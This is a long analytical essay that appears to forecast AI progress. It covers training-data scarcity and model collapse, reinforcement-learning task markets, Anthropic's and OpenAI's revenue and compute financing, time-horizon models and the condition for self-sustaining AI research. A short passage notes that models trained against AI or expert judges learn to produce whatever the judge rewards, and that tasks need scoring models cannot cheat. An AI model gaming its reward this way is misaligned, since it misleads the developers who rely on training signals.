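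| 5.17 times (better training methods) | 27 times | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times (images and video) | 100 times | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media would make training data last about a year and a half longer. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because that would violate users' privacy and rival companies control different parts of it.

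Paying people to write more is too expensive to fill the gap. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies do pay experts, but to teach models things that the web covers badly. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and researchers to grade answers and supply training data, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent of that came from AI model companies, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

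The quantity of data is tiny by comparison. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to these experts, or roughly $410 million in that half-year. If they earned $50 an hour and did nothing but type at 40 words a minute, they would produce about 25 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the dataset in the Grok 4 example.

### When training on model output does damage

AI models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But training models on this text may cause "model collapse", in which each generation loses some of the variety of the one before.

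A simple calculation shows how this happens. If you draw 100 random numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and keep repeating the process, the curve tends to narrow. The standard maximum-likelihood fit underestimates the variance by 1 per cent on average in each round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original (0.99^100). Rare values disappear first, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as early collapse. In late collapse, the output no longer resembles the original data.

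Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable, and recovery as nearly impossible, when models learn only from synthetic data. But developers can keep their old human text. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes between replacing the previous data in each generation and adding to it, and argues that collapse is not inevitable when the human share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding to the data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but also that some models collapse anyway. Newly collected human data helps too, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight it must be given to prevent collapse.

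*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This would be a serious problem for anyone training on today's web, which already contains AI-written text. But the proof concerns a theoretical model of learning, and some developers, including Motif's, deliberately train on synthetic questions and answers.

A major difference between the failures and the successes is whether anything checks the output. *When Models Don't Collapse* studies a setting where nothing corrects the synthetic data, so errors pass from one generation of models to the next. If a computer runs each program or checks each proof and discards those that fail, the remaining data contain information that the model did not have. Villalobos and colleagues found the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where such checks are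 possible. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

### The supply of checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check and needs little human text, because the model generates most of its own training data, as DeepSeek R1 did. This is also the main reply to the argument about sparse models, because developers who run short of text can use additional compute to have the model attempt more problems. Epoch AI concludes that human text may run out before 2030 but that training data as a whole will not.

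Tasks are then the scarce input. Each needs a problem, an environment to work in and a reliable way to score the result. According to SemiAnalysis, over 35 companies sell such environments. Some sell copies of websites such as DoorDash for AI agents to practise on. Each copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

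Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of training a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, using the task once costs $480. Using it five times over its lifetime costs $2,400. Mechanize argues that companies should therefore pay for good tasks, since bad ones waste this compute. Mechanize sells tasks, but its reasoning holds if its assumptions about attempt length and token price are correct.

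In an interview, Mechanize adds that a training run typically uses each task only a couple of times. A task used twice yields 64 million tokens, so generating the 41 trillion tokens in the Grok 4 example would take about 640,000 tasks. If each cost $2,400 to make, all of them would come to $1.5 billion, which companies that spend tens of billions on chips can afford. It may be harder to find enough people who can design difficult tasks with scoring that a model cannot cheat.

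There may also be a limit to what models can learn from generated data, because a model can learn only from solutions it sometimes finds. Epoch AI points to early evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more, but the original models caught up somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts and then overtook them. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The training runs were short, however, so they don't show what far more compute can achieve.

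### Fields without cheap feedback

A computer can check a formal proof or test a program within seconds, as often as necessary and without harming anyone. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1 improved most in fields where such checks provide clear rewards for training.

In medicine, a developer can check some of a model's answers, for example by comparing its reading of an old scan with the later diagnosis. But the result of a treatment may take years to appear, and the records don't show how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment. Epoch AI notes that any drug approved by 2030 through the usual clinical trials was already in development in 2025.

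Managers get even less feedback. A company can reorganise only occasionally, and its profits also depend on its competitors and the economy. In politics, people disagree about what counts as success, so even complete data on a policy's results would not give a score that everyone accepts.

Developers can use human experts or other AI models as judges instead. This extends reinforcement learning to legal advice or business plans, but the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. Expert judgement is also slow and expensive, which is one reason firms like Mercor are growing.

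Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to. But a photograph's location is also easy to check, so the example is little evidence that skills will carry over to management or politics. The models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that such skills do not yet carry over far.

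## Whether revenue and AI-assisted research can sustain the growth

Generated data can replace scarce human text, but developers must pay for the compute that generates it, just as they pay for chips and power. Two feedback loops could keep the growth going. In the first, better models earn more revenue, which pays for the compute to build still better models. In the second, AI systems speed up AI research, so developers get more out of the compute they have.

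### Revenue and compute spending

Computing cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in these costs at 4 times a year, compared with 3 times for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

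The same money normally buys about 30 per cent more compute each year, so quadrupling spending in a year should buy about five times the compute. In 2026 it probably bought less, because the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 per cent by May.

Anthropic's revenue has so far kept up with the growth in compute spending. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to the share prospectus cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion from an amended prospectus. Quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent, but at the lower rate revenue would still grow 4.6-fold a year, slightly faster than compute spending.

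Anthropic spent about 59 per cent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than under its long-term ones. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 per cent, down from 19.

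Most other revenue figures are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year and are less reliable than quarterly accounts. Press reports put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July. If July brought in a twelfth of that, or $5.4 billion, the quarter's total implies that August and September averaged only $5.8 billion each. Either growth slowed a lot within the quarter or the July figure was too high.

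Only run rates are available for OpenAI. A source told Reuters in October that the company had reported a run rate of $50 billion to investors and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was seeking money from those investors at the time, and it declined to comment. The two companies also count revenue differently when a customer buys access through a cloud platform. Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

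Despite these problems, the growth is too large to be an accounting effect. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, find that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. One explanation is that AI agents for programming became good enough for wide use in late 2025, which caused a single burst of growth. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. If this explanation is right, growth will slow again unless models become good enough for another widespread use.

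You and Bye also calculate the longest the growth could last. Sales of generative AI are approaching $200 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If they tripled every year, they would equal today's world economy in ln 1,000 / ln 3 = 6.3 years. You and Bye do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but they argue that within about six years, either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

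Anthropic has already made spending commitments that depend on continued growth. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, 13 times its present annual revenue, with substantially all of it going to compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If, for illustration, the payments were spread evenly over five years, they would come to $179 billion a year. Anthropic would then need annual revenue of about $300 billion if compute still took 59 per cent of revenue. Revenue would reach that level in one year at the third quarter's pace, or in just over two if it doubled annually. At 30 per cent a year it would take almost six years, longer than the payments would last.

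### Capital expenditure and borrowed money

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70 per cent a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23 per cent. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and exceed it by about 38 per cent a year later (1.70/1.23 = 1.38).

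Oracle had passed the crossing point by June 2026, while Microsoft would not reach it until the third quarter of 2028. Amazon was close. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. A company that passes the crossing point can therefore stay solvent, but its further growth depends on savings, lenders or shareholders. According to FactSet (2026), the five are increasingly borrowing, issuing shares and leasing.

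Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, with consensus forecasts of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion for each year to 2030. If spending stayed flat, the computing capacity that these companies add each year would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.3-fold a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast for that year's spending by half, from about $485 billion to about $730 billion. Their flat forecast for 2028 to 2030 is therefore weak evidence that spending will level off.

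Lenders have been willing to finance growth well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys AI chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when such systems are sold, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion, which is last in line for repayment, pays 8.5 per cent. Project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with Google covering part of the risk.

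Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth in the near term. The loans support this, since investors lent some of the money with only Anthropic's payments and the chips as protection. But Broadcom and Google's backing moves the risk to them without removing it. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just when they had to cover Anthropic's payments, so their backing would be least secure when lenders needed it.

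Anthropic can also raise money from shareholders. Its stock market debut in November 2026 brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private sales of shares brought the total to over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had no other income, that would pay for 2.7 years of compute at the present $40 billion a year, but only about 13 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Investors' enthusiasm changes quickly. Between early October and mid-November, prospective buyers lowered their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion.

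### Spending as a share of American output

Even willing investors cannot fund exponential growth for long once spending is a noticeable part of the economy. If spending grows by a factor of g a year and the economy by a factor of n, the time until spending reaches a given share of output is

years = ln(target share / present share) / ln(g / n)

The table assumes that spending keeps growing by 70 per cent a year and the economy by 5 per cent, including inflation. It uses two reasonable starting points. The first is American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks, which was 1.4 per cent of the country's output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The second is worldwide capital expenditure on AI, which was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of American output.

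| Share of US output | Years from 1.4% | Years from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 3.9 |

On these assumptions, spending would reach a tenth of American output between 2029 and 2030. Halving the starting point would delay that by less than a year and a half.

Compute spending by the leading developers is smaller but growing faster. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $90 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of American output. If that spending grows by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, it would pass 10 per cent of output in about three years.

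For a while, the two companies can grow faster than the industry by renting a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth in compute would require total capital expenditure to roughly triple every year (a factor of 4/1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of present American output.

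Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The argument from exponential growth then becomes circular, because growth in compute is supposed to be evidence that AI will transform the economy, but compute can keep growing at that rate only if the transformation is already under way.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

One forecaster, writing before revenue surged in 2026, made a similar argument from the cost of a single training system. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100 chips and cost $4 to $5 billion. A system for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22 to $35 billion. Every two years, the cost was rising about sixfold and the compute of the largest training runs about 14-fold. If the trend continued, a system would cost $150 billion in 2028, which the forecaster considered borderline plausible, and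 $900 billion in 2030. Nobody would pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

If funding stopped growing, compute would still grow as chips became cheaper, by a factor of about 2.2 every two years. The slowdown, measured on a logarithmic scale, would be

ln 14 / ln 2.2 ≈ 3.3

Progress that used to take one year would then take more than three, to the extent that it depends on pretraining compute. The forecaster expected this slowdown between 2027 and 2029 and concluded that if AI had not become transformative by then, it would be less likely to do so in any later year.

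If funding stalled, compute might get cheaper because chip makers' profit margins would probably shrink. The forecaster estimated that these margins make up at most 60 per cent of the cost of a system. Removing them entirely would therefore make compute up to 2.5 times cheaper, a one-time gain equal to almost three years of ordinary price improvement. But a critic pointed out that better chips depend on research budgets, which would also stop growing if sales did.

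The surge in revenue has made the 2028 system look affordable. Its $150 billion cost, spread over five years, is $30 billion a year, less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A $900 billion system would cost $180 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's commitments on the assumption used above, although those also cover the compute for serving customers. The limit is therefore likely to come later than the forecaster thought, but not by much, because when costs rise sixfold every two years, twice as much money delays it by only about nine months.

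### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

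Here C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the gain from better algorithms. F is an unspecified function, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up with more compute, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

A can grow at a constant rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. This requires F to be a power law and the horizon's growth rate to be a fixed multiple of compute's, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

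Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years, because the tasks models can complete that reliably would be shorter when the slowdown begins. More of the progress towards month-long tasks would therefore happen at the slower pace.

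To check the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, compute and time horizon had a nearly straight-line relationship with a similar slope in both families, although it flattened somewhat at the top. Correcting for larger models having too little training data for their size removed part of the flattening. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

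Newer models have made these dates outdated. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was already a working week in September 2026, and if recent trends continue, horizons will reach a working month in 2027. The rule can still be applied to the newer trend. The table starts from a horizon doubling time of 129 days and assumes that this rate corresponds to compute growth of 4.5 times a year.

| Growth of compute per year | Horizon doubles every | Time from 40 to 167 hours |
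|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 4.2 months | 9 months |
| 2.5 times | 7.0 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 15.7 months | 32 months |

If the recent trend holds until 2028, a slowdown that begins then would therefore come too late to delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks. It would affect AI's ability to do tasks that take a year or more.

The rule may also be less strict than that. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four around the time reasoning models arrived, and no known acceleration in compute explains the change. A new method can evidently break the proportion, and another could do so again, though one might not be found.

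The model also leaves out researchers, but an extension adds human labour as a second input to research. If the number of researchers keeps growing when growth in compute slows, the delays become shorter. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that the two would slow together. But if AI systems can do the work of researchers, the supply of research labour no longer depends on hiring people.

### The condition for self-sustaining research

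The same equation shows when AI research could accelerate on its own. Let R be the total research effort, so that

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

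If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without new chips. If λ is smaller, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the contribution of research effort, and progress slows down. With the invented values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, when algorithms become twice as good, research effort contributes 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as much and ideas are 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as hard to find. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent with each doubling.

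This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate itself keeps rising. Mathematically, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which many forecasts call the "singularity". Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before that date and bend it into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when frictions would slow growth in AI research, where automation has only just begun.

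One such friction is the need for compute to run experiments. Extra AI researchers can propose more ideas, but they have to share the same chips to test them. In the extension by Whitfill and colleagues, research effort combines labour L and experimental compute E:

R = L^α × E^(1 − α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If L grows in proportion to A while E stays fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

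α × λ > β

With α = 1/3 and the same invented values as before, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.4, so the condition fails. The growth rate now falls by 13 per cent with each doubling of A instead of rising by 15 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues set α to zero in their main model, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, so the long delays they find are not evidence that it won't happen.

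AI researchers could still make a large difference if the condition fails, as long as compute keeps growing. Let a and c be the logarithmic growth rates of algorithms and compute. AI labour grows at a rate of a + c, because both better algorithms and more chips allow more AI researchers to run. For steady growth, β × a must equal λ × (c + α × a), which gives

a = λ × c / (β − α × λ)

With the invented values, algorithms would improve at three times the logarithmic growth rate of compute. With a fixed human staff, the two rates would be equal. If funding stalled and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would improve 1.5-fold a year with human researchers and about 3.4-fold with AI researchers, once growth became steady. Automated research could offset much of a financial slowdown without causing explosive growth, but it would still need new chips every year.

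The real exponents are very uncertain. In the compute-only model, λ/β is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which experimental compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as training compute did, λ/β is ln 3.5 / ln 4.5 = 0.83. But the earlier range for language models, 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, gives a ratio between 0.4 and 1.1. The ratio is higher if human labour also matters and has grown more slowly than compute. We therefore cannot tell from past data whether λ exceeds β, let alone whether α × λ does.

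How much labour matters is just as uncertain, though developers seem to spend heavily on experiments. Final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The rest goes on other research, such as testing ideas that may never reach a released model. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore a plausible bottleneck, but better researchers might need fewer experiments.

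### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI now does a substantial part of the work at leading developers. By Anthropic's count, Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

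The share of research work that AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent refers to the time the work used to take, and Claude now does that part instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to take over at least half the work. The calculation leaves out extra projects that nobody would have attempted without AI, but it fits Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress had not doubled for any sustained period.

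Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and nothing suggests that research output is growing nearly as fast. Either the additional use is worth much less than the initial use, or other parts of research are limiting the results.

The best evidence of a real speed-up is the faster rise that METR found in Anthropic's internal capability index. But AI may not have caused it. Naam objects that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, and the company's compute spending was also growing fourfold a year over the same period. Even if AI caused all of the speed-up, that would not show whether the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds, because AI systems doing research raise the growth rate even when it fails. We could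 tell the difference only if compute stopped growing, since progress would then keep accelerating if the condition held and slow down if it failed.

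## How fast firms and institutions take AI up

AI developers can use a new model in their own research as soon as they trust it. A bank or a hospital first needs access to the model, then its staff have to start using it regularly, and eventually its managers have to reorganise work around it. Each stage moves at its own speed, so anyone who judges real use, the third step of the argument, by the number of people with access will expect it far too soon.

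### Access, regular use and reorganised work

Access to AI can spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later more than 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using the company's services every week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition* (2025). But a weekly user may ask only one question a week, so the number is weak evidence of how much work people hand over to AI.

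Regular use by firms is growing much more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on this survey, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a rise to about 22 per cent over eight months. TechInformed (2026) cites a government figure of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

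Half of American firms will use AI by early 2031 if the share that use it keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, or around the end of 2029 if the share follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent. Both dates depend on two rounded numbers, and an error of one percentage point in either would change the estimated pace by a quarter.

The survey also counts all firms equally, whatever their size. Weighting them by employment raises the share at the turn of the year from 18 to 32 per cent. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use it on their own initiative, at firms that do not report using AI.

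Older figures from the Census survey are not comparable with these, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". A Federal Reserve note (2026) implies that about 9 per cent of firms said yes to that question in mid-2025. Use had been growing by 68 per cent a year, so the old question would have given about 12 per cent by the end of 2025. Most of the apparent doubling to 18 per cent therefore comes from the new wording.

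Firms do not expect a sudden surge in AI use. In the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected use to grow by over a quarter in six months but it grew by only 14 per cent. By late 2025 their expectations had become quite accurate.

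Reorganisation is harder to measure. The best recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

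Although 80 per cent of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. The figure was 39 per cent a year earlier, in the survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). With samples of this size, a fall of two points could easily be chance, but a large rise would have been visible.

| Stage | Measure | Level | Recent change |
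|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weekly users of OpenAI's services | over 800 million (December 2025) | from zero in about three years |
| Regular use | American firms using AI in any function | about 22% (July 2026) | up 4 points in eight months |
| Reorganisation | Large organisations scaling agents | 40% (mid-2026) | up 13 points in a year |
| Financial result | Organisations reporting any profit effect | 37% (mid-2026) | flat |

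The rows describe different populations. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. That is four times the Census share, partly because over a third of the respondents worked for very large organisations. Scaling agents is also only a rough sign that a company has reorganised its work, since it can add agents to an old process without changing it.

In McKinsey's survey, about 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of profits to AI and described its effect as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the view that firms profit from AI only after they reorganise their work. But the group contains only 92 people, who judged their own success, and companies that are good at redesigning work may also be well run in other ways. McKinsey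 also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells advice on such redesigns.

### What happens to the extra code

Programming is the best place to study whether faster work leads to better results, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

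The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. They also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose use did not change. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started, and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

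The extra changes piled up at the review stage. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

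Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not obviously suffer. But that measure does not capture faults that take a long time to appear or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), traces the extra code from developers to users. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing and managing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately. The table shows the factor by which each measure had increased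 once developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps were appearing, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users.

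Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily more code can make up for a shortage of this work, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions.) If both count equally and start at 1, this gives for a single stage

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

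Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because the human work sets the limit. Output doubles only if the human work doubles as well, or if AI takes over enough of it to have the same effect. The equal weights on code and human work are only an illustration, but output would have a ceiling with any weights.

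Human work may not fully explain what happened after release. People have limited time to find and try new apps, and the data cannot rule out that the additional apps are worse. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI. Some of the missing output may therefore be in use inside companies, where downloads and ratings would not record it.

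### Electric motors and the case for slow diffusion

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of human, organisational and institutional change limits how fast a technology spreads through the economy, however fast the technology improves. Faster chips don't directly shorten the time workers need to learn what a tool is good for, managers need to rearrange jobs and responsibilities, or legislators need to settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

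Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often meant building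 a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022. In older collections, the estimated rise was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Old code seems to limit the gains from a new tool, as an old factory does. But the newer collections also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause.

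### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

AI reaches people through the phones and computers they already own, whereas electric motors needed wires, power stations and new buildings. Where there are no other obstacles, AI can spread within months. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, which had appeared only in the first half of 2025, and estimated that 16 to 23 per cent of the projects were already using them. By the end of 2024, AI had helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

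These figures measure regular use by programmers, who are used to trying new tools and can usually do so without asking anyone. They don't show that a bank's compliance department will adopt AI as fast.

AI differs more fundamentally from the electric motor in that it can do part of the work of adoption. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the program that links it to a company's old database, or train the staff who will use it. The company studied by He and colleagues removed much of its review bottleneck in this way within a year. In the formula above, AI then supplies some of the human work too, which raises the ceiling on output.

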